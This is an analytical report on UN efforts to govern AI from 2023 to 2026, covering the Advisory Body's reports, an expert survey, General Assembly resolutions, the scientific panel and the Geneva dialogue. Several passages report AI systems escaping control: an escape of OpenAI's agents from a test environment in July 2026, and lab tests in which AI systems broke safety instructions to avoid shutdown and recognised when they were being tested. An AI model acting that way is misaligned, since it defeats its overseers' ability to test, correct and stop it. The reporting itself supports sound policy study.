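At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, opposed "establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI" and rejected imposing one country's rules on others, according to the verbatim record. He wanted each state to regulate the companies operating on its territory. Both academic designs conflict with this view, and the import bans conflict with it most directly.

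Russia might not have been able to block an agency, because it has no veto in the General Assembly and other states could found an organisation by treaty. The agency could do most of its work without Russia, because the leading AI developers were in other countries.

American reluctance was a much greater obstacle. In the same debate the American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, did not mention a new agency, though this was only weak evidence of opposition. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Council explicitly that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. Without American consent, an agency could not inspect the data centres of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in the United States.

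Many other governments worried about access. In the July debate, China had asked for equal access to AI for developing countries, and the United Arab Emirates had warned that overregulation could hold back emerging economies. Neither said that a UN agency would restrict access, and China supported a central coordinating role for the UN. But a country without advanced AI might understandably be suspicious of the nuclear model, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons while five recognised powers kept theirs.

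The designs could make this worse. Under the plan from Trager and colleagues, a poor country with no AI regulator might lose export markets even if it had never trained a dangerous model. It would need an exemption or help to qualify. The IAEA responded to similar worries by sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and the Collaborative would do the same for AI. Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would achieve much in countries without the necessary education, infrastructure and local businesses. An agency that wanted poorer countries' support would therefore have needed a large development budget as well as inspectors.

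### The Advisory Body's decision

Guterres left the question to his Advisory Body, whose terms of reference included the possible functions, form and timing of an international AI agency.

In its interim report of December 2023, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that AI had too many uses and interested parties to be governed by an exact copy of any existing institution. It decided to settle what international bodies should do before choosing their form, and did not propose a single model. It did, however, want "a new organizational structure" to take on coordination and supervision.

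The interim report also estimated how long each function would take to set up. Scientific assessment would need 6 to 12 months and standard-setting 12 to 24. The functions most relevant to catastrophic risk, which are enforcement, verification and an emergency response system with "off-switches", would each take more than 36 months.

The final report of September 2024 advised against creating an agency for the time being. After its consultations, the Advisory Body concluded that the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far". It also found little interest among governments in "an expensive new organization", and it wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. Instead, it recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, a scientific panel and other measures. One member, Jimena Viveros Álvarez, said in Silicon Republic's *UN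 AI body* that the group did not "yet" recommend an agency with enforcement functions.

The political reason is more convincing. Governments would have to found an agency, fund it and admit its inspectors, and they had shown little enthusiasm for the idea, so proposing it would probably have achieved little. The claim that nobody had made the case for an agency is weaker, because the report itself contains much of that case. The Advisory Body warned that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. Its own example of gradual progress was chemical weapons, where states took 94 years to move from the first limits in 1899 to a full convention in 1993, which is not an encouraging precedent for AI.

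According to the report, governments could reconsider the decision if they saw signs of superintelligence, or the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, or that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. It could also monitor systems capable of causing grave breaches of human rights, a function that OpenAI's version lacked.

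A lighter option was a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 without a treaty to combat money laundering. Its members review one another, and countries that ignore its recommendations suffer damage to their reputation. The Advisory Body considered it a useful template for AI. The G7 could have built something similar on its code of conduct, but it chose a reporting framework in which companies report on themselves.

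### The proposal in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, neither of which can inspect developers or enforce rules. Governments had in effect chosen the IPCC from the models Guterres had named. By December 2026, three years after the interim report, the UN had no AI agency.

Some supporters of binding rules focused on what an agreement should contain before asking who would enforce it. In September 2025 a public appeal called for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. National laws could supply some of the terms, but almost none for military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across the countries it examined. Governments often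 do not publish the rules they apply to such systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 arguably met the Advisory Body's first condition, which required only the "prospect" of systems that nobody could contain. It did not meet the second, because investigators could tell whose agents they were. The Advisory Body left any decision to begin formal negotiations to member states, so a government that opposes an agency can say that the risk is not yet serious enough.

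OpenAI's public requests had also become more modest. At the Security Council in September 2026, Altman asked for common standards and warning channels, which would not require the inspectorate he had proposed in 2023. As long as the United States continues to oppose global governance of AI, a UN agency could set standards and train officials in countries that want help, but it could not inspect most of the developers OpenAI had proposed it for.

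## The Secretary-General's advisory body and its two reports

António Guterres announced the Advisory Body in New York on 26 October 2023, four days before the G7 published its code of conduct. In July he had warned the Security Council about existential risk. At the launch, according to a UN press release (2023), he set aside "doomsday scenarios" and said that malicious uses of AI could weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy. He also hoped that AI would let developing economies skip outdated technologies.

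### Mandate and members

The terms of reference gave the body one year, which Guterres could extend. Members had to deliver a first report on options for governing AI by the end of 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024. Donors funded the work outside the regular UN budget, and a small secretariat in the office of Guterres's technology envoy supported it. Members also had to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left them little room to propose restrictions on companies or governments.

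Governments nominated candidates, other people came forward through a public call, and Guterres chose the members. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reports over 2,000 nominations on its website, while slides from its secretariat give a figure of more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures could be right if some people were nominated more than once. By either count, about one candidate in fifty got a place.

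The 39 members came from 33 countries and worked in governments, companies, universities and civil society. The terms of reference called for a balance of gender, age, region and expertise but set no quotas. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council and the director of an AI centre at a Moscow university. Two members, Yi Zeng and Zhang Linghan, were Chinese academics. Russian and Chinese experts helped write these reports, but neither country had a part in the G7's code.

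Members also disagreed about which dangers mattered most. Yi Zeng had told the Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on existential risk, had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Abeba Birhane was known for her research on bias in the data used to train AI, and Nighat Dad for defending digital rights in Pakistan.

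SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three members held senior posts at leading AI developers: Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Manyika co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas of Spain.

This arrangement invites an objection about conflicts of interest, because the executives were advising on rules that could cost their employers a lot of money. Campaigners made a similar objection to the scientific panel that later grew out of the body's work. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called for strong safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance", and for panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests both at nomination and throughout their terms. The same reasoning applies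 to an Advisory Body with a Google executive as co-chair.

The UN's standard answer is that members served in a personal capacity, which is weak because an executive who gives a personal opinion still has an employer. Two more persuasive points are that the three were a small minority and that much of the knowledge about advanced AI is inside companies. The members' first report also criticised the industry, complaining that AI governance in many countries amounted to "self-policing". Their final recommendations placed no obligations on companies, which could reflect industry influence or the reluctance of governments.

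### The interim report

Members first met online in late October, split into five working groups and gathered in New York on 7 and 8 December. They published their interim report on 21 December, less than two months after the launch. In it, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed five principles:

1. Govern AI inclusively, for the benefit of everyone. All countries should have a part in the rules, and people in poorer countries should be able to build AI as well as use it.
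2. Govern it in the public interest. Self-regulation is insufficient, so states need to enforce binding norms.
3. Govern data at the same time, and promote shared public data for problems such as climate change and health.
4. Make governance universal, with a network of institutions that includes companies and civil society as well as states.
5. Base it on the UN Charter, international human rights law and commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs).

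The first and third principles are mostly about development, and the fifth combines development with rights. None of the principles is specifically about catastrophic risk, though binding norms in the public interest could cover it.

The members then listed seven functions that international institutions should perform, and arranged them by how much authority each would need, starting with the least:

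1. **Horizon scanning.** Independent experts would report, perhaps every six months, on where AI was heading and what risks it might bring.
2. **Compatible rules.** A global framework endorsed at the UN would help national rules to work together and keep them consistent with human rights.
3. **Standards and safety.** The UN would help to harmonise technical standards and ways of managing risk, for instance by linking national AI safety institutes.
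4. **Development and use.** Common arrangements for testing, data exchange and legal liability would help small companies to operate across borders.
5. **Shared resources.** Countries would pool data, computing power and training in support of the SDGs.
6. **Monitoring and emergency response.** Governments would report incidents and respond together to threats to international stability.
7. **Compliance and accountability.** States would report on how they followed agreed norms, some of which might be binding, and would have a way to settle disputes.

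The sixth function is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. In explaining it, the members wrote that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and that nobody could rule out "rogue AI escaping control". They suggested borrowing from central banking, where regulators watch for dangers to the whole financial system as well as to single banks. But this function was near the top of the scale of authority, so it would be among the first that governments dropped if they wanted something modest.

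In its press release, the UN (2023) listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions. But in the report, members wrote only that they could not rule out a need for binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and that non-binding norms could also be important.

### How the members sorted risks

The Advisory Body first grouped the risks of AI by their origin. Some come from the technical limits of AI, such as harmful bias and invented answers. Others come from people misusing it, for example to spread deepfakes. A third group arises when people and AI interact, and includes excessive trust in machines, loss of skills and unemployment.

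The members called the rest "larger safety issues". These included autonomous weapons and a possible arms race, live biometric surveillance by the police, and AI that nobody can control or contain. The category combines a well-documented threat to privacy with a possible threat to the survival of humanity. People had proposed "red lines", or outright bans, for both. The members themselves supported one, against machines that target and harm people autonomously.

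The members gave existential risk half a sentence. They mentioned concern that uncontrollable AI "could pose an existential threat to humanity", and they added in brackets that people disagreed about whether and how to assess such threats, but took no position themselves.

The advisory body also declined to rank the risks or attempt a complete list, which it called "a fool's errand" because AI and its uses change so quickly. It wrote that there was no consensus on how to assess or address the risks, but it borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental policy to argue that scientific uncertainty should not stop governments from acting.

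The advisory body offered a table of who or what AI might harm, rather than a ranking: individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems, and values and norms. This is useful for thinking about harms that fall unevenly. For example, if a hiring system works well for most applicants but rejects many disabled people, a list of technical faults might record a small error rate, while a table of vulnerable groups would direct attention to the people the system excludes.

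The method handles catastrophic risk much worse. The table puts AI's interaction with defences against CBRN weapons on the same line as self-driving cars, under the life and safety of individuals. It has no entry for humanity as a whole or for loss of control over AI systems. It also doesn't help a government with a limited budget choose between bias audits and defences against an engineered pandemic, since both protect vulnerable people.

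The members did support a form of ranking in which a future institution would classify AI models on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. They estimated that it could begin within 6 to 12 months. They did not suggest where the boundaries should lie and, like the G7, left others to decide how much danger is too much.

They also worried about "missed uses", the benefits people lose through too much caution. AI in schools might threaten pupils' privacy, for instance, but hundreds of millions of children lack decent education, so keeping AI out also does harm. For many poorer countries the immediate problem was more basic, as 2.6 billion people still had no internet access.

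### Consultations and the survey of experts

The Advisory Body invited comments on the interim report until the end of March 2024 and held consultations that spring. According to a press release from the UN (2024), over 2,000 people took part, and members reviewed more than 250 written submissions. They also held 18 detailed discussions on specific subjects with over 500 experts. Three sessions covered peace and security, and others covered children, health, agriculture, gender, work and faith. None was announced as a session on loss of control, though the subject may have come up in those on security or standards.

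At the body's request, the technology envoy's office surveyed experts between 13 and 25 May. It invited people from its own networks and those of the body's members, then sought more participants from regions with few replies. It received 348 responses from people of 68 nationalities. Half of the respondents came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States and Canada. Just over a third said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

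The office mainly asked respondents how concerned they were that harm from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" over the next 18 months. They answered on a five-point scale for AI in general and for 14 kinds of harm. Overall, 71 percent were concerned or very concerned. The office also asked how fast AI would advance, which trends might surprise people and who was most at risk.

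The results for ten of the 14 kinds of harm were as follows:

| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and other damage to information | 78% | 51% |
| Use by states in armed conflict, such as autonomous weapons | 75% | 46% |
| Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% | 48% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% | 42% |
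| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 67% | 38% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 33% |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 37% |
| Harm to workers, such as unemployment | 52% | 22% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% | 16% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 11% |

Loss of control therefore ranked second to last among the 14 harms, and only it and the last-ranked harm worried fewer than half of the experts. The experts were about three times as likely to be very concerned about disinformation, inequality or weapons.

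The survey does not show that most experts dismissed catastrophic risk. Respondents rated their concern that harm would get much worse by November 2025, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2035 could answer "not concerned". They did not rate how bad the worst outcome might be. Concern about terrorism might mean a biological attack that killed millions, or a series of frauds, and extinction was not on the list. A short horizon also favours harms that were already common, such as deepfakes. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, eight months after the period the survey covered.

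The sample also has limits. Americans made up 21 percent of respondents, and 57 percent of all respondents lived in the Western group's countries. The Advisory Body published no response rate, so it is hard to know whether people who worried about AI were more likely to reply. Experts in the networks of a UN office may think differently from engineers at AI companies. The survey is better evidence of what experts connected to the Advisory Body considered urgent in 2024 than of what experts in general believed.

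Respondents outside the West were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than Western respondents, averaging 3.28 against 2.95 on the five-point scale. Western respondents were more concerned about disinformation, averaging 4.28 against 4.13. The three members that raised loss of control in the 2023 Security Council debate were also from outside the West. Neither the survey result nor the debate is strong evidence alone, but together they weaken the common assumption that loss of control is a worry of rich countries that poorer ones do not share.

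Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, with the largest gaps on human rights violations and discrimination. Of the 188 people who gave usable answers to an open question about who was most at risk, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI concluded from these varied responses that any agreed list of risks would depend on who was asked.

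### The countries left out

The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, nearly three weeks after the original deadline. The report argued that the world had plenty of AI principles, but that many countries had no part in writing the rules, the bodies that wrote them did not coordinate, and too few commitments led to action.

To measure the first gap, the members counted the states that had joined each of seven initiatives from outside the UN. These were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a GPAI declaration of 2022, the G7 ministers' statement of December 2023, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty. A country did not count as a party just because it belonged to the EU or the African Union.

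Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none of the seven and 21 had joined only one. The regional differences were very large:

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| African | 48 of 54 | 89% |

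The choice of sample somewhat exaggerates the exclusion. The G7 ministers' statement could have only seven national parties, and the count omits the dozens of governments in the Hiroshima Process's Friends Group. The members acknowledged that some initiatives were open to later supporters but doubted that enough countries would join quickly.

The count also gives a government that endorsed a finished declaration the same weight as one that spent two years drafting a treaty, but a different method would be unlikely to remove the contrast between Africa and Europe. Participation was also inconsistent among the countries that did attend. China and Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse.

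The members said this mattered because people affected by a technology should have a say in its rules, and because rules that cover only some countries may not work, since developers can exploit weaker rules elsewhere. They added that exclusion had shaped the agenda. Subjects such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict received relatively little attention in the main initiatives, although they were priorities in some regions.

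### The seven recommendations

The members proposed seven measures to fill these gaps:

| Recommendation | What it would do | Gap it answers |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, with extra reports on new dangers | Governments know much less about AI than the companies that build it |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and share serious incidents voluntarily | The UN has no regular meeting on AI governance open to all states |
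| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find where new ones are needed | Standards bodies use words such as "fairness" and "safety" without agreed meanings |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that share expertise, data and computing power | National and regional training efforts are poorly connected and short of money |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data sets, models and testing tools | No existing fund is large enough or has the mandate |
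| Global AI data framework | Set common principles and model contracts for training data | Data is missing for much of the world, and countries may compete by weakening their rules |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | Many UN agencies work on AI, but none covers the whole subject |

In 2025, states created versions of the first two, a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

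The case for the standards exchange rests partly on the growing number of AI standards. Four international standards bodies had together adopted 3 by 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. The members wanted the UN to help the existing bodies agree on what their terms meant, rather than write more standards. This aim is modest, but it would make safety tests easier to compare.

The fund, the training network and the data framework are all meant to support development. The Advisory Body estimated that closing the worst gaps would cost between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including donated services. It also cited a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run. At the lower estimate, the fund's whole annual budget would pay for five such runs. The members therefore had smaller models in mind for poorer countries, such as one that could train farmers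 in their own language, and did not promise them the most advanced AI.

A second survey, in August 2024, gave some support to this emphasis. The technology envoy's office asked 121 experts when AI was likely to bring major progress on the SDGs. Of these, 46 percent expected it within three years in richer countries, but only 21 percent expected it that soon in poorer ones. The respondents blamed weak infrastructure, lack of computing power and a shortage of trained people. A fund could help with all three, though $1 billion a year would not be enough to bring reliable electricity to everyone who lacks it.

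The Advisory Body made no separate recommendation on catastrophic risk. The panel could warn of new dangers, and the dialogue could discuss incidents too large for one state to handle. The Advisory Body also suggested that the dialogue begin by comparing "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" across countries. That would have been valuable, because the G7's code of conduct left such thresholds to each developer. But the dialogue could only compare thresholds, and the UN would impose no consequences on a developer that exceeded one.

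### What changed between the reports

The five principles stayed the same, as Global Partners Digital observed in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), but the members changed how much they proposed to do about each concern. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights and digital policy, had supported the members' work throughout the year.

In its final report, the advisory body was more cautious in its claims about catastrophic risk. The interim report had said in the body's own voice that uncontrollable AI might threaten humanity's existence. In the final report, the body wrote that some of the people it had consulted feared "even extinction" while others expected boundless benefits, and that it did not know which future was more likely. It said it had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks "based on science", and that current systems showed no signs of superintelligence.

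That choice is defensible for a group that wanted results within a year, but "near-term" and "based on science" are separate standards, because there can be good evidence for a risk that is several years away. Climate change is a clear example, and the members themselves cited it as a warning about acting too late.

The proposals changed more. The December 2023 report listed monitoring, emergency response and enforcement among the functions that international institutions should perform. The September 2024 report described them as possible tasks for an agency that the members did not recommend creating for the time being. Their consultations had persuaded them that enforcement would require states to accept treaty obligations first. A treaty is necessary for enforcement but less so for emergency planning, since governments can agree on whom to call in a crisis without one.

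Weapons were an exception. In the final report, the members urged states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and called for a clear ban on AI that selects and attacks targets by itself. They also wanted controls to keep powerful AI systems away from criminals and terrorists. These proposals are in a box on security, outside the seven recommendations, so the new institutions would not have been responsible for them.

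Human rights became more prominent in the text. The fifth principle, which ties AI governance to human rights law, had received the strongest support in the consultations. The members concluded that human rights "must be at the centre". They added a page on children, said children should not be subjects of AI experiments, and asked for limits on addictive design. They wrote that human rights should guide the panel's view of risk and the exchange of good practice in the dialogue.

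The recommendations offered little to people whose rights AI had violated. Some of the groups consulted had asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth", and members had suggested in the interim report that states report on AI much as they do in the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. The seven final recommendations include no such review, no complaints procedure and no remedy for someone whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a job or a benefit.

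Development gained the most space between the interim and final reports. By a rough count, a sixth of the interim report's numbered paragraphs deal with access to AI and its benefits. In the final report, the chapter on "common benefits" alone takes up a quarter of the numbered paragraphs and contains three of the seven recommendations.

The pattern makes sense given what each concern requires of governments. Reducing catastrophic risk means inspecting or restricting powerful companies, and protecting rights means letting outsiders judge how a state treats its own people. Many governments dislike both. Money for a development fund is also hard to raise, but the fund does not require any government to accept supervision. The Advisory Body dropped the proposals that governments were least likely to accept, which were also the ones that mattered most for reducing catastrophic risk and protecting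 rights.

Guterres approved of the advisory body's report. In the UN's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he recalled that AI had brought immediate and long-term risks, "including to human rights", and that a few countries and companies held much of the power over it.

### A majority consensus

Both reports carry a notice that they represent "a majority consensus" and that no member had to endorse every point. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". They did not record which members disagreed or on which points.

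This makes the reports hard to use as evidence of what any member believed. Yi Zeng and Jaan Tallinn were on record as taking the risk of extinction seriously, yet they put their names to a text that presents it as one extreme of a debate. They may have changed their minds, lost the argument or decided that a scientific panel was worth the compromise. With 39 members and a year to write, the body was likely to favour proposals that nobody strongly opposed.

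Members were free to choose their own emphasis in public. On the day the final report appeared, Fortune published *AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations* (Rajani, 2024), a commentary by Nazneen Rajani, a member who ran an AI company. She was advocating the report's findings rather than dissenting from them. Her headline is blunter than anything in the seven recommendations, which would have left the large companies free to develop AI much as before.

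## The UN scientific panel and global dialogue

The Advisory Body could only make recommendations, so its proposals needed the support of governments in the General Assembly. While its members were still writing their final report, the Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States drafted the first resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The Assembly encouraged the testing of AI systems before and after release, and tools for identifying AI-generated content. It also called on states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Safety in the resolution mostly meant protection from accidents, malicious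 users, bias and loss of privacy. The resolution does not address extinction or AI escaping human control.

China drafted the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote and with American support. It focuses on what developing countries lack, such as training, infrastructure and access to technology. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", probably a reference to American restrictions on chip exports.

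The texts overlap a good deal, although their titles suggest a contest between safety and capacity building. The American resolution also covers digital divides, and the Chinese one repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Both sponsors wanted the support of developing countries, which make up most of the Assembly. The resolutions differ more clearly in who was supposed to act. The American text calls for every government to adopt safeguards, while the Chinese text mainly calls for richer countries to share what they have. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military AI.

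### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. IISD traces two of its commitments, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, to the Advisory Body's recommendations. But the body's final report came out only three days before the adoption, and drafts of the Compact had included both ideas since the spring. The interim report and the consultations that followed it are more likely to have influenced governments.

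| Recommendation | What governments agreed in the Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | To establish one within the UN | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue | To start one, beside existing UN meetings | Adopted, with less ambition |
| AI standards exchange | To call on standards bodies to work together | Diluted |
| Capacity development network | To support training and partnerships, without a new network | Diluted |
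| Global fund for AI | To ask the Secretary-General for a report on voluntary financing | Diluted |
| Global AI data framework | To set up a working group on data governance in general | Diluted |
| AI office in the Secretariat | To ask for a plan for a broader digital office, built on the technology envoy's | Diluted |

Governments committed to only two of the seven proposals in roughly their original form, the panel and the dialogue, though no subject disappeared completely. Both cost little and placed no duties on anyone. The three measures meant to support development did badly, although the Advisory Body had given them the most space. The Advisory Body had already left out most of the supervision that governments disliked, and governments then avoided most of the spending it proposed. Nearly two years later, the new panel's first report still described the global fund as a proposal.

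### What the Assembly decided in 2025

Creating the two bodies took another eleven months, including several months of negotiations in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly adopted the rules, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

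The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, as ARTICLE 19 and other campaigners had asked. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. In a June draft published by the UN (2025), the paragraph establishing the panel did not yet include the words "balanced geographic representation".

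The panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one summary report a year, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees fit. It has no laboratory and no right to information from companies. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For instance, the panel could report how often AI agents disobey instructions, or compare the results of licensing laws in different countries, but it should not tell governments to license developers.

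Governments also limited both bodies to the non-military domain. This is a large gap for a panel meant to assess catastrophic risk, because it may study how a model could help a terrorist design a pathogen but not how the same model could help a state weapons programme.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, although the Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. Its seven listed topics include safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights and human oversight. The Advisory Body had suggested the voluntary sharing of serious incidents and the comparison of risk thresholds, but neither is on the list. According to Brookings, the G7 took up incident sharing at its 2026 summit.

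The panel and the dialogue must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The Assembly may consider whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact, in a session that begins in September 2027.

### The American objection

Guterres chose his 40 candidates from more than 2,600, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 included two Americans, two Chinese and eight people from African countries. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote.

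The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The complaint about regulation is weak, because neither body can regulate anything. The complaint about the UN's mandate is hard to reconcile with American policy two years earlier, when a previous administration asked the same Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI. The representative also counted human rights among the UN's core missions, and they are one of the panel's main subjects.

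The American worry makes more sense as a prediction. The co-chairs of the 2027 dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. A finding by the panel could become part of such an understanding, and later part of a rule that most countries support and the United States does not. Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that his government rejected international control of AI, and a government with that position has some reason to object early, even to a body that only writes reports.

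Supporters answered the objection in different ways. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said that such countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain's representative argued that AI creates an interdependence requiring governance "that no State can build by itself". Guterres, quoted by AP (2026), said the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Uruguay and Guterres addressed fairness, which the United States had not. Spain answered the objection more directly, since rules in one country cannot stop harm caused by a system developed in another.

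Some supporters had conditions of their own. Britain wanted the panel to publish how it would use evidence and handle disagreements. China wanted capacity building to be a "core issue" in its work. Ukraine objected to the member nominated by Russia, citing a possible conflict of interest through a state-owned bank.

Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for the developing countries' bloc, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The Assembly's procedure is a compromise between these aims, in which governments approve the members but a UN office cannot edit what they write.

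American opposition did not stop the panel, but it could make the panel's work harder. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and the panel depends on what they choose to publish.

### The first dialogue, in Geneva

The dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN names the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Many of these countries had taken no part in the main earlier AI initiatives, so the attendance alone was an achievement.

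It was also a practical problem, because if each of the 163 delegations had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have lasted more than thirteen hours, not counting companies or campaign groups. The organisers therefore divided part of the meeting into thematic discussions. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists themes including the social and economic implications of AI, and closing AI divides through capacity building and digital access.

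The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two, as given in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN Innovation Network (UNIN), are mostly about development. Participants agreed that AI holds promise if countries build capacity as well as gain access, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits. CADE's account of the recurring themes adds human rights and the protection of children, but not weapons or loss of control. A summary by two ambassadors is not a negotiated agreement, and such a short list of themes may leave out a lot. Still, the emphasis fits the purpose the Assembly had given the dialogue.

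People who work on development reacted favourably but impatiently. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called the meeting a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation were narrowing. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The dialogue has no budget for projects, so it could provide neither. It will meet again in New York in May 2027.

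### The panel's Preliminary Report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting. Its 40 members had only four months to assess the whole field, and a full report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was much more direct about catastrophic risk than the Advisory Body had been. It presented loss of control as its own finding, while the Advisory Body had only reported other people's fears. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It said that novices might use AI for malicious purposes, including in biotechnology, and that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and warned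 that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The panel did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

The panel's co-chairs went further than its report in a UN (2026) press release. Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, spoke of risks "to our species". The report makes the narrower claim that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and most broken instructions would not be catastrophic. It also says that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but lists the extent of the risk among the questions researchers cannot yet answer.

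Rights take up more of the report. The panel covers surveillance, discrimination, deepfakes, election interference and chatbots that flatter users in distress, with particular attention to children. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also describes existing legal tools, such as more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities that offer a practical basis for assessing AI's effects on human rights. This is more useful to someone harmed by an algorithm than the Advisory Body's general support for human rights, although the panel cannot hear complaints either.

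The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent. The panel argues that access to AI products is not enough, because a country that relies on foreign models has little influence over their standards and safeguards. Machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Poor support for these languages is therefore a safety problem as well as a development problem, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in East African languages.

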